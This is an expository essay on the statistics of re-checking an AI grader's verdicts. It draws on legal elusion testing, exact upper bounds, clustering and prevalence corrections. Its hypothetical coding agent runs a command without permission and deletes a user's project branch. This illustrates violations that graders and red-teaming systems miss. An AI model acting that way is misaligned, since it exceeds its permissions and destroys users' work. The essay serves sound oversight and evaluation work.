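Lawyers use a similar check when they search for documents. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, often from collections too large for people to read in full. Lawyers use keyword searches or *technology-assisted review*, in which software learns from human decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. To find out what the search missed, they may then run an *elusion test*, in which people read a random sample of the documents the search discarded. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate, also called the false omission rate.

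Elusion testing, in which a party to a lawsuit samples the documents its search set aside, is the closest working precedent for re-checking a grader's passes, and opponents have had good reason to look for flaws in it. In a patent case against O2COOL, Deal Genius ran keyword searches, produced 54 documents, and sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 it had set aside. It found 2 relevant documents in the sample, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed one more search, which found 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

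Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, ruled in July 2023 that Deal Genius must review the results of yet another search. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, he estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained and wrote that the 0.08% rate might be "misleading". His further point, that the 28 new documents raised doubts about the sample's reliability, is weak. The sample contained none of them, but a random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of containing any. The better reason for concern is that the sample already implied that the searches had left behind roughly ten times as many relevant documents as they had just produced.

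Litigation over Biomet's hip implants shows the same gap between the two rates on a larger scale. According to a 2013 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, a keyword search cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. Samples indicated that 0.55% to 1.33% of the unselected documents were relevant, compared with 1.37% to 2.47% of the whole collection. The midpoints of those ranges imply that the search missed about 39% of the relevant documents, but the ranges allow anything from 18% to 78%. The court still accepted Biomet's process. The National Law Review's *Court Permits Combination of Predictive Coding and Keyword Search* (2013) objected that the court had relied on precision rather than recall.

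A more serious objection is that a review may lose relevant documents outside the discard pile. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study of 45,004 documents from an archive on opioid marketing. In one of its two reviews, software chose documents for a team of 24 people to read. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the elusion test put this review's recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the entire collection without knowing the earlier decisions, and by that measure the review had found only 64% of the relevant ones. The 64% is imprecise because it is based on just 73 relevant documents, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

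This is largely because the elusion test sampled only the discard pile, which held documents that nobody had read. If the software showed a reviewer a relevant document and the reviewer wrongly marked it irrelevant, that document was in neither the production nor the discard pile, so the elusion sample could not include it.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2024 comparison with similar results. In five comparisons, recall figures from elusion samples alone were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than those from samples of all the groups. The article's author works for an e-discovery services company and has criticised elusion testing in court since 2013, but some judges have reached the same view. In the Insulin Pricing litigation, Express Scripts wanted to exclude documents that had gone through quality-control review from its sample. eDiscovery Today's *Informal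 Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that Judge Singh was concerned about the effect on recall calculations and ordered sampling from the full set of documents.

AI testing can lose transcripts in the same way. Suppose staff review the grader's 2,000 flags and wrongly dismiss some of the 1,600 real violations among them as false alarms. Those transcripts are recorded as harmless, but a sample of the grader's passes cannot include them. The same applies if a simple filter removes transcripts before they reach the grader, or if the developer drops transcripts on which the grader crashed. The sampling frame should cover every transcript that the final report treats as free of violations, whichever step led to that classification.

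Losses from successive steps also compound. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, software with 80% and human review with 75%, which together find only 42% of the relevant documents. If a filter kept 90% of violations and the grader caught 76.6% of those, the developer would find about 69% of all violations.

Grossman and Cormack, who study document review at the University of Waterloo, also doubt that samples of the usual size can measure recall precisely. Lawyers often sample about 2,400 documents because that gives a margin of error of two percentage points for a simple proportion. The margin for recall can be several times larger, so they think such a sample may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

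Some teams draw an elusion sample, resume the search if the result is poor, and test again until they pass. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this procedure tends to stop when a lucky sample makes the search look better than it is. A developer who keeps adjusting the grader's instructions and drawing new samples until one looks good would overestimate the grader in the same way.

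### Red-team findings and the attempts behind them

Re-checking a red-teaming system's findings exposes only false alarms, as re-checking flags does. Suppose the system produced the 100,000 transcripts in the running example, with one attempted attack in each, and reported the 2,000 flags as findings. Even if every finding proved correct, the developer would have no evidence about successful attacks that the system missed.

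The developer can estimate those misses by sampling from the 98,000 attempts that the system graded as failures, as long as it keeps the logs. If Petri's auditor rolls back a conversation, for example, and the judge scores only the final version, a violation in the abandoned branch never gets a verdict. The developer needs to save those branches and decide before sampling whether each one counts as an attempt.

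A miss in this frame matters less if the system reported another attempt that exploits the same weakness, because engineers can fix the weakness from one report. Attempts often share a weakness, so the 490 misses could represent anything from 490 unknown weaknesses to a handful that the developer already knows about. When reviewers find a successful attack that the system graded as a failure, they should check whether the findings already include the weakness it exploited.

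A sample of verdicts cannot include types of attack that the system never tried, so reviewers could re-read all 98,000 failed attempts, confirm every one, and still learn nothing about those attacks. The developer would need evidence from other sources, such as planting a known weakness to see whether the system finds it, or asking human experts to attack the model independently.

A missed attack can also leave others untried. If the judge in an adaptive system such as *CART* wrongly grades a successful attack as a failure, the system may abandon an approach that would have led to worse results. Even if a random sample includes the original attempt, it cannot include follow-ups that the system never tried. When reviewers find such a miss, the developer should restart the search from that point.

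### A flagged transcript with a worse violation in it

Suppose a coding agent runs a command without permission and later, in the same transcript, deletes a branch of the user's project. The grader correctly flags the transcript for the unauthorised command but overlooks the deletion.

This transcript counts as a success on all four measures. It is one of the 1,600 correct flags, so it is not among the 490 misses, and a sample of passes could never include it. A sample of flags might include it, but a reviewer asked only whether the flag is right would say yes and go on to the next transcript.

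The oversight doesn't change the number of conversations reported to contain a violation, because that count already includes this transcript. But it is as damaging to a claim that the agent never destroys its users' work as any of the ten severe misses among the passes.

One solution is to record a verdict for each rule in each transcript. With ten rules, the batch would hold a million verdicts, and the overlooked deletion would appear as a pass on the rule against destroying work. Reviewers could then find it in a sample of passes. Many graders already produce enough detail for this. CAISI's reviews, for example, have separate categories of cheating. But recording verdicts by rule does not help if both violations fall under the same rule, as when the grader flags the deletion of a temporary file but misses the deleted branch.

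Reviewers can catch both cases if they judge each flagged transcript from scratch and record the most serious violation they find. There are only 2,000 flagged transcripts, so reviewers could do this for all of them in the 333 hours it takes to read them. If they only confirm the violation the grader reported, the developer may fix the agent's handling of permissions and close the case while the agent can still delete a user's work.

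## How many verdicts to re-check

Reviewers have time to read all 2,000 flags but not all 98,000 passes, so the developer has to decide how many passes they should read. The number depends on how low an error rate the developer wants to claim and how many misses the reviewers find. The calculations below treat the reviewers' decisions as correct.

### When the reviewers find no misses

Let p be the false omission rate, the share of all passes that are misses. A randomly chosen pass is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a sample with no misses would occur only 5% of the time:

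(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would be even less likely, so the developer can rule out those rates with 95% confidence. For 300 passes, the equation gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), so a bound of 1% requires 299 passes.

The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. A 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, made this "rule of three" widely known. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend it for samples larger than 30. At 30, the rule gives 10%, while the exact figure is 9.5%.

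| 95% upper bound on the false omission rate | Misses found in the sample | Passes to re-read | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 50 |
| 1% | 1 | 473 | 79 |
| 1% | 2 | 628 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 499 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 29,956 | 4,993 |

Reducing the bound tenfold takes about ten times as much reading. The sample in the last row would take one person roughly two and a half years to read, and could still leave nine misses among the 98,000 passes, which matters a great deal if any of them is severe.

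The developer can't push the upper bound below the true miss rate just by re-checking more passes. That rate is 0.5% in the running example, so a sample of 2,995 passes would contain about 15 misses on average, and the developer would have almost no chance of drawing a sample with none. Tighter bounds are available only to a developer whose grader misses very few violations or whose model rarely breaks the rule.

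### Exact bounds when there are misses

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If reviewers find k misses in n passes, the upper bound is the miss rate at which a sample of n passes would contain k or fewer misses 5% of the time. When k = 0, this reduces to the equation above. For 5 misses in 1,000 passes, the bound is 1.05%, or about 1,030 misses in the batch.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson method *exact* because it uses the actual probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its one-sided 95% upper bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. Most software reports a two-sided interval by default, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 5 misses in 1,000, that interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. For 300 verdicts with no misses, the upper limit is 1.22% if two-sided and 0.99% if one-sided,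 so a safety report should specify which it uses.

Simpler formulas can fail badly when errors are rare. The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. With no misses in the sample, the observed rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even if the sample has only ten verdicts.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson score interval for pass-or-fail data in samples of 15 to 100. The interval gives sensible results when a sample contains no errors, and it is a good choice for describing a model's score. But as a one-sided upper bound on the error rate after 300 clean passes, it gives 0.89%, and a grader with a true error rate of 0.89% would produce such a sample nearly 7% of the time. I would use the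 exact method for a safety claim, where the mistake that matters is setting the bound too low.

*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that search code for bugs, compared an LLM judge with the majority view of three people on six sets of 100 items. In the first set, the judge agreed with the majority on 95 items. The judge answered "no" to 76 items, and the majority answered "yes" to 2 of those.

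The observed false omission rate is therefore 2 in 76, or 2.6%, and the exact upper bound is 8.1%. The judge's miss rate is even less certain because people answered "yes" to only 23 items. The judge missed 2 of them, so the observed rate is 8.7% and the upper bound is 25%. A judge with 95% agreement on 100 items could therefore still miss a quarter of the items people would answer "yes" to.

### The correction for a finite batch

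The formula (1 − p)^n treats the batch as if it were endless. In reality reviewers never draw the same pass twice, so every correct pass they read leaves fewer places for the misses to hide. If a batch of N passes contains D misses, the chance that a sample of n includes none of them is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The developer's upper bound is the largest D for which this chance is still at least 5%.

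For a batch of 98,000 passes, the correction hardly matters until the sample is a sizeable part of the batch. A 1% bound requires 298 clean passes instead of 299, and a 0.1% bound requires 2,920 instead of 2,995. A 0.01% bound requires about 25,400 instead of 29,956, because the reviewers would be reading a quarter of the batch.

The correction saves more reading in small batches. If one type of scenario produced only 500 passes and the developer wanted a separate 1% bound for it, reading 196 of those passes and finding no errors would be enough. Leaving out the correction is safe, because the developer then reads more than necessary but never claims too much.

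### What 300 clean passes would show

Suppose the reviewers in the running example read 300 passes and find no misses. The upper bound of 0.99% still allows about 970 misses among the 98,000 passes. The reviewers have also read all 2,000 flags and confirmed that 1,600 are correct. With 970 misses, the grader would have missed 38% of the real violations.

The developer would also have been lucky to find no misses, because at the true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing none. Finding just one miss would raise the bound to 1.57%, or about 1,540 misses, and the possible miss rate to 49%.

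Allowing for a few misses improves the odds of supporting the 1% bound but requires more reading. With this grader, whose true rate is half the bound, the developer has a 32% chance of finding no more than one miss in 473 passes and a 39% chance of finding no more than two in 628. For an 80% chance of supporting the bound, the developer would need to read about 1,940 passes, over six times the minimum in the table, and allow up to 12 misses.

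It is better to choose the sample size by working backwards from the claim. If the developer wants to say that the grader misses at most 10% of violations, and the grader has correctly flagged 1,600, then it can have missed at most 178, which is 0.18% of the passes. Supporting that claim takes about 1,650 reviewed passes with no missed violations among them, or 275 hours of review. A 5% limit takes about 3,500 such passes. This grader would almost certainly fail both tests because its true miss rate is 23.4%.

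A safer model makes the grader harder to check. With 160 correct flags instead of 1,600, a 10% miss rate would mean only about 18 misses among the same number of passes, and reviewers would have to read roughly ten times as many passes to rule out a higher miss rate.

These figures treat the number of correct flags, 1,600, as known. If reviewers only sampled the flags, that number would be uncertain too, and the developer would have to split the 5% risk between two estimates. Giving each 2.5% raises the number of passes that reviewers must re-check from 299 to 368 for a 1% bound.

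### Is the upper bound too pessimistic?

A 95% upper bound is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who use such bounds to be conservative can go wrong when they feed them into later predictions or decisions. If the developer budgeted repairs for 970 misses, for example, the budget would be nearly twice what the true 490 required. The paper proposes a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst states beforehand how plausible each error rate seems (the *prior*) and then updates that judgement with the sample.

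The paper also warns that priors meant to express no opinion can produce conflicting results. For 300 clean passes, a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible gives a 95% upper limit of 0.99%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.64%. The difference is more than 300 possible misses, and the data give no reason to prefer either prior.

The Bayesian approach makes sense for a developer's internal decisions, especially if the developer has good records of how similar graders performed. For a claim that outsiders have to accept, I think the exact bound is better because it doesn't depend on how much the developer trusted the grader beforehand. The developer can report the observed rate beside the bound so readers don't mistake the bound for an estimate.

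### Random selection and missing answers

This arithmetic assumes that every pass had the same chance of being selected. The assumption fails if the sample is the first 300 passes in a file sorted by scenario, or if reviewers can put back transcripts they don't want to read.

Reviewers are likely to skip long transcripts, for example. Suppose the longest tenth of the passes (9,800) contain half of the 490 misses, and reviewers skip those passes. The miss rate among the remaining 88,200 is 0.28%, so the chance of a clean sample of 300 rises from 22% to 43%. Worse, the developer would apply the resulting bound to all 98,000 passes, although the sample supports no conclusion about the long ones.

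Some sampled items may be impossible to judge, perhaps because a transcript is corrupt or in a language no reviewer knows. Replacing them with easier items introduces the same bias. The cautious rule is to count each one as a miss. Three unjudged items in a sample of 300 with no other misses would then raise the bound from 0.99% to 2.6%, so it is worth finding someone who can read them.

### Several transcripts from one scenario

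Testers often run the same scenario many times, and a grader that misjudges a scenario may get most of that scenario's transcripts wrong. Errors also cluster by type of prompt. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models follow research integrity norms, three people relabeled about 200 responses from each of five prompt styles. LLM judges agreed with people least on covert prompts, but people also agreed with one another least on those, so some of the disagreement probably reflects hard cases rather than careless grading.

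The formulas for a finite batch remain valid when misses are bunched, as long as reviewers draw individual passes at random from the whole batch, because each draw has the same chance of finding a miss. Bunching becomes a problem when reviewers save time by drawing scenarios and reading several transcripts from each, since the second transcript from a scenario adds less information than the first.

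Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of transcripts read per scenario, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if verdicts on transcripts from the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives an approximate *effective sample size*.

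If reviewers read 10 transcripts from each of 30 scenarios and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 transcripts give as much information as about 107 independent ones, so finding no misses supports an upper bound of 2.8% on the miss rate instead of 0.99%. To lower the bound to 1%, the reviewers would have to read about 840 transcripts, still at 10 per scenario.

In an extreme case, the batch comes from 1,000 scenarios with 98 passes each, and all 490 misses are in five of them. The grader is then wrong about every pass in those five scenarios and right about all the rest. A sample of 30 scenarios avoids all five 86% of the time, so the developer would probably find no misses in 300 passes and claim a 0.99% bound. The design effect is 10, so the correct bound is 9.5%. If the reviewers had drawn 300 passes individually, they would have covered about 260 scenarios, and the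 chance of finding no misses would have been the usual 22%.

The developer can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because the calculation needs errors to compare. It could use a value from an earlier check of the grader on similar scenarios. Without one, it is safest to assume that ρ is 1 and count scenarios instead of transcripts. Drawing passes individually avoids the problem and usually adds little work, unless the reviewer must first study long background documents for each scenario.

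### Choosing the bound before looking

The 5% risk of error holds only if the developer fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose the developer plans to read 299 passes, finds one miss, and carries on to 473, the table's figure for one miss, then to 628 if a second miss turns up. Each row of the table is correct on its own, but this procedure gives a bad grader three chances to be accepted. A grader with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would be accepted 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. Some methods allow repeated looks, but they need stricter limits at each stage.

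The developer also needs to choose the confidence level beforehand. One miss in 299 passes gives a 95% bound of 1.58%. The developer could still report "1%" from the same sample by switching to 80% confidence, and a hurried reader might not notice the change.

The judge must also stay fixed. If a developer adjusts its instructions after seeing where it disagrees with the human labels, the judge will fit those labels better than the rest of the data, so its errors will look rarer than they are. Arawjo compares this to "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Arawjo advises tuning on separate items, which the developer should set aside before anyone looks at the data.

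### How few labels other studies use

Researchers who check AI graders usually collect far fewer human labels than they would need to show that misses are rare. They mostly want to estimate an average score or overall agreement, and common cases are enough for that. Kim notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review, and offers a formula for choosing that number when estimating an average.

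The formula starts with the number of human ratings that would be enough without an LLM. As the LLM rates more items, the required number of human ratings falls towards 1 − R² times that number, where R² is the squared correlation between the LLM's ratings and the human ones. For example, suppose 200 human ratings would be enough without the LLM, and R² is 0.7. If the LLM rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. With 100 human ratings, the LLM needs to rate only 400 items.

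The developer in the running example would learn little from those 65 reviews. Even 200 human ratings would measure a 2% violation rate only to within about two percentage points. A sample of 65 transcripts from the whole batch would have a 73% chance of containing none of the 490 misses.

For comparing experimental conditions with methods that correct for the judge's bias, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. Arawjo also sets a target R² of at least 0.4 for the judge, which for pass-or-fail data corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

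The grader in the running example easily meets that standard, with an R² of 0.61 and a kappa of 0.78, but it misses 23.4% of violations. If reviewers re-checked a random sample of 30 transcripts from its batch, they would have about a 76% chance of agreeing with the grader on all 30.

Arawjo addresses this problem in a footnote, noting that perfect agreement on 30 items "raises more questions than it answers" and that the correction method would treat such a judge as flawless. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them. This keeps the analysis from assuming the judge is perfect, but it doesn't replace an upper bound, which for 30 clean passes is 9.5%, or more than 9,000 possible misses.

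Some studies try to make a small sample more informative by selecting which items people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) have other LLMs score all the items, then draw 20 random candidate subsets. People label the subset in which the judge's agreement with those LLMs is closest to its agreement with them across all items. The study tested budgets of 5 to 50 labels on sets of 300 items, with five judge models.

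Metric Match reduced the average error in estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The gain is much less dependable in any single study. Metric Match usually did better when averaged over many trials, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and with larger budgets it often won no more than half.

Metric Match also gives up the unbiased estimate that a safety claim needs. Unell and colleagues aim for a small average error instead, and their selection depends on other LLMs' judgments of the items. If those LLMs share the grader's blind spots, the selection step would not reveal it. I would use the method to choose between candidate graders, and a plain random sample to bound the chosen grader's misses.

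Dividing the batch into groups and sampling at random within each one can reduce the number of verdicts people need to check. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied LLMs that grade how relevant a document is to a search. They simulated people checking one item at a time until the estimate of the LLM's average error size had a margin of error of 0.05 or less. With simple random sampling, this took between about 450 and 1,530 labels, depending on the model and the document collection. Sampling separately within each grade the LLM had assigned cut that number by between 22% and 76%.

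The same approach increased the number of labels needed for kappa on one collection, where the LLM had graded over 85% of the items irrelevant. For one model, the number rose from about 1,300 with simple random sampling to about 3,000 with two strata. In the running example, 98% of the verdicts are passes, so a developer who wants a kappa value might face a similar problem. Bounding the misses doesn't involve kappa and needs only the sample of passes.

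Their stopping rule would also be unsafe when misses are rare, because it relies on the Wald interval. If the first few passes checked are all correct, that interval has zero width, so a developer who applied the rule without a minimum sample size would stop almost at once.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. In its tests, the researchers aimed to have humans label 500, 1,000 or 1,500 items, which was 5%, 10% or 15% of the total. The intervals remained valid when the researchers biased the LLM judges, made their errors highly correlated, or had them all fail together on about 8% of the items. The intervals are valid because the human audits are chosen at random, and better judges only reduce the number of labels needed.

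## Using the sample to correct the reported result

A developer can use the human re-checks to correct the violation rate in the safety report, as well as to find out how often the grader is wrong. Showing that the grader is good enough to rely on requires a low miss rate, but correcting the reported rate only requires an estimate of how far the grader's errors push it up or down. Even a poor grader can therefore contribute to an accurate figure. Kim points out that an LLM can reduce the number of human ratings a study needs even when it predicts those ratings only modestly well.

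An accurate corrected rate is therefore not evidence that the grader is accurate. A grader that missed half of all violations would fail any sensible quality test, but with enough human labels the developer could still report an accurate rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The people who test positive include some who are healthy and exclude some who are ill. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

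Let r be the true violation rate, m the grader's miss rate, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning false alarms as a share of all acceptable transcripts. The grader flags a share 1 − m of the violations and a share f of everything else, so

reported rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Solving for r gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

r = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the running example, the grader's reported rate is 2.00%, its miss rate is 23.4%, and its false-alarm rate is 0.41% (400 out of 97,910). The corrected rate is therefore (2.00% − 0.41%) / 0.761, or 2.09%.

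The correction is tiny only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel in this batch. They would cancel exactly at a true rate of 1.71%, and the same grader would do much worse on other batches:

| True violation rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---:|---:|
| 0.21% | 0.57% |
| 1.71% | 1.71% |
| 2.09% | 2.00% |
| 10.00% | 8.02% |

If a developer cut the model's true rate tenfold, from 2.09% to 0.21%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.00% to 0.57%. Most of the remaining flags would be false alarms.

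The formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f, when violations are rare. If the developer estimated f at 1% instead of 0.41%, the corrected violation rate would fall to 1.3%, and an estimate of 2.5% would make it negative. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed data.

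Their example shows that a small validation study can make the corrected estimate very imprecise. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

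The formula fails when 1 − m − f, known as Youden's J, is zero, because the grader then flags violations and acceptable transcripts equally often. J is 0.76 in the running example and would be 1 for a perfect grader.

### Uncertainty from the human labels

The developer doesn't know m and f and has to estimate them from transcripts that people have judged, called the calibration set. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that allows for chance in both the grader's results and the calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

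[reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / N + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f) / n₀ + r² × m(1 − m) / n₁] / (1 − m − f)²

where N is the number of transcripts the grader judged, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of acceptable and violating transcripts in the calibration set.

If people re-checked 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the whole batch, they would judge about 979 acceptable and 21 in violation. The corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.37 percentage points, with nearly all of the uncertainty coming from the human labels. The 21 violations would contribute almost as much of it as the 979 acceptable transcripts.

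With so few errors, the method used to turn a standard error into an interval matters. Rogan and Gladen's interval relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group before calculating, so a judge that makes no errors in the calibration set is not assumed to be perfect. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained it, except near the true rate at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

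They also recommend choosing the mix of calibration items instead of leaving it to chance. For the example grader, their rule gives roughly 130 violations and 870 acceptable transcripts, which would reduce the standard error from 0.37 to 0.30 points. But nobody knows which transcripts are violations until someone has read them. The developer could bring in known violations from elsewhere, but those might be easier or harder for the grader to detect than the ones in the batch.

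If people are going to judge 1,000 transcripts anyway, the developer could simply report the violation rate they find. That rate has a standard error of 0.45 points, which is larger than the corrected rate's, so the correction is worth making here, though it isn't always. Lee and colleagues derive the condition for a judge that is equally accurate on violations and acceptable transcripts. At a violation rate of 2.09%, such a judge would have to be right about 98.1% of the time for the corrected rate to be more precise than the human labels alone. The example grader is right on only 76.6% of violations, but it makes up for this by being right on 99.6% of acceptable transcripts, which are far more common.

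### Error rates borrowed from another model

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when violations become more or less common, as long as the grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. In the safer batch from the table, the grader reports 0.57%, and correcting this with the old values of m and f gives the true rate of 0.21%. Adding the old net error of 0.09 points would instead give 0.66%, about three times the true rate.

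Measuring m and f on one model and reusing them to correct the result for another can increase the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this kind of reuse on two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, Qwen's apparent lead grew to 33 points, and the 95% interval excluded any lead for Gemma.

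The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the borrowed error rates. A correction based on separate human labels for each model did put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval still excluded the true difference. Both J values are unusually low, and the example grader's 0.76 is much safer. But to find out whether m and f have changed, the developer needs people to label some of the new model's transcripts, which reduces the saving.

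### The grader's average plus a human correction

When the human labels come from the batch itself, the developer does not need to estimate m and f at all. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the grader's average over the whole batch and adds the average difference between the human and grader verdicts in the sample:

corrected rate = grader's average + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict)

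A verdict of "violation" counts as 1 and a verdict of "acceptable" counts as 0. The difference for each transcript is the reviewer's score minus the evaluator's, so a miss gives 1, a false alarm gives −1, and agreement gives 0. If reviewers re-check 1,000 transcripts and find 5 misses and 4 false alarms, the average difference is 1 in 1,000, or 0.10 percentage points. Adding this to a reported rate of 2.00% gives a corrected rate of 2.10%.

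*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientific data sets in which a machine-learning system supplies most of the measurements. The method requires no assumptions about how that system works. A grader's bias shifts its average over the batch and its average over a random sample by the same expected amount, so the bias cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

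Kim derives a more general version by treating the unread transcripts as missing data, since each has a grader verdict but no human verdict. The *doubly robust* estimator predicts the missing human verdicts from the grader's, then divides each observed difference between a human verdict and its prediction by the probability that the transcript entered the sample. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Here the developer sets the probabilities, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are bad.

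If every transcript has a 1% chance of selection, each disagreement represents 100 transcripts. Five misses then add 500 to the count of 2,000, and four false alarms subtract 400, giving 2,100, the same answer as before. The method also works when flags and passes are sampled at different rates. With the earlier sample of 500 flags and 1,000 passes, the corrected count is 2,000 − 400 + 490, or 2,090.

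### How precise the corrected rate is

The correction varies from sample to sample only because of the transcripts on which people and the grader disagree. In the running example, 0.89% of transcripts are of this kind, so with 1,000 re-checks the standard error is close to

√(0.0089 / 1,000) = 0.0030, or 0.30 percentage points

The human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.0209 × 0.9791 / 1,000), or 0.45 points. A 95% interval around the true rate would run from about 1.5% to 2.7% with the grader's verdicts included, and from 1.2% to 3.0% without them. Including the verdicts narrows the interval because the grader's errors are rarer than the violations.

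The grader's raw rate is off by only 0.09 points, so here the correction will usually make it less accurate. People would have to re-check roughly 10,000 transcripts before the corrected rate was typically as accurate as the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the Rogan-Gladen correction can also make an estimate less accurate.

An agreement rate of 99.1% means 890 errors, but the developer can't know in advance how many of them are misses. If all 890 were misses, the true rate would be 2.89%, and if all were false alarms, it would be 1.11%. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that, in general, a grader with agreement rate A can be biased by as much as 1 − A in either direction. Unlike the raw rate, the corrected rate comes with an interval that allows for the grader's bias.

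Small samples can make that interval misleading. A random sample of 200 transcripts has about a 17% chance of containing no disagreements. The method would then leave the rate at 2.00% and put its standard error at almost zero. The developer should state in advance how it will handle this case, for example by using an exact bound on the misses.

The developer can improve the estimate slightly by giving the grader's verdicts less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies every grader verdict by a weight λ, both in the batch average and in the differences. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. Any value fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The best value here is about 0.8, because 80% of flags are real violations and almost no passes are. Using it lowers the standard error from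 0.30 to 0.28 points.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically. In large samples with yes-or-no verdicts, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is at least as precise as any of the standard alternatives the paper considers. The basic version of prediction-powered inference comes next, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is the least precise, which is consistent with its 0.37 points in the running example.

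The gap between the two methods is wider with poor judges. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models. Each estimate used human labels for a tenth of its 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide using prediction-powered inference with the best weight, and 76 to 96 points wide using Rogan-Gladen. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a single batch with its own random sample, while Rogan-Gladen is mainly useful when the labels come from somewhere else.

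### How many human labels the grader saves

Kim's sample-size formula, which gave the figure of 65 human ratings in place of 200, comes from the variance of the doubly robust estimator. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would be enough without an LLM, N the number of items the LLM rates, and π the share of those items that people also rate. The two designs are equally precise when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

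The 1 in the square brackets represents the variance that would remain if people rated all N items. The other term is the variance added by the missing human ratings, and it shrinks as the LLM's ratings predict the human ones better.

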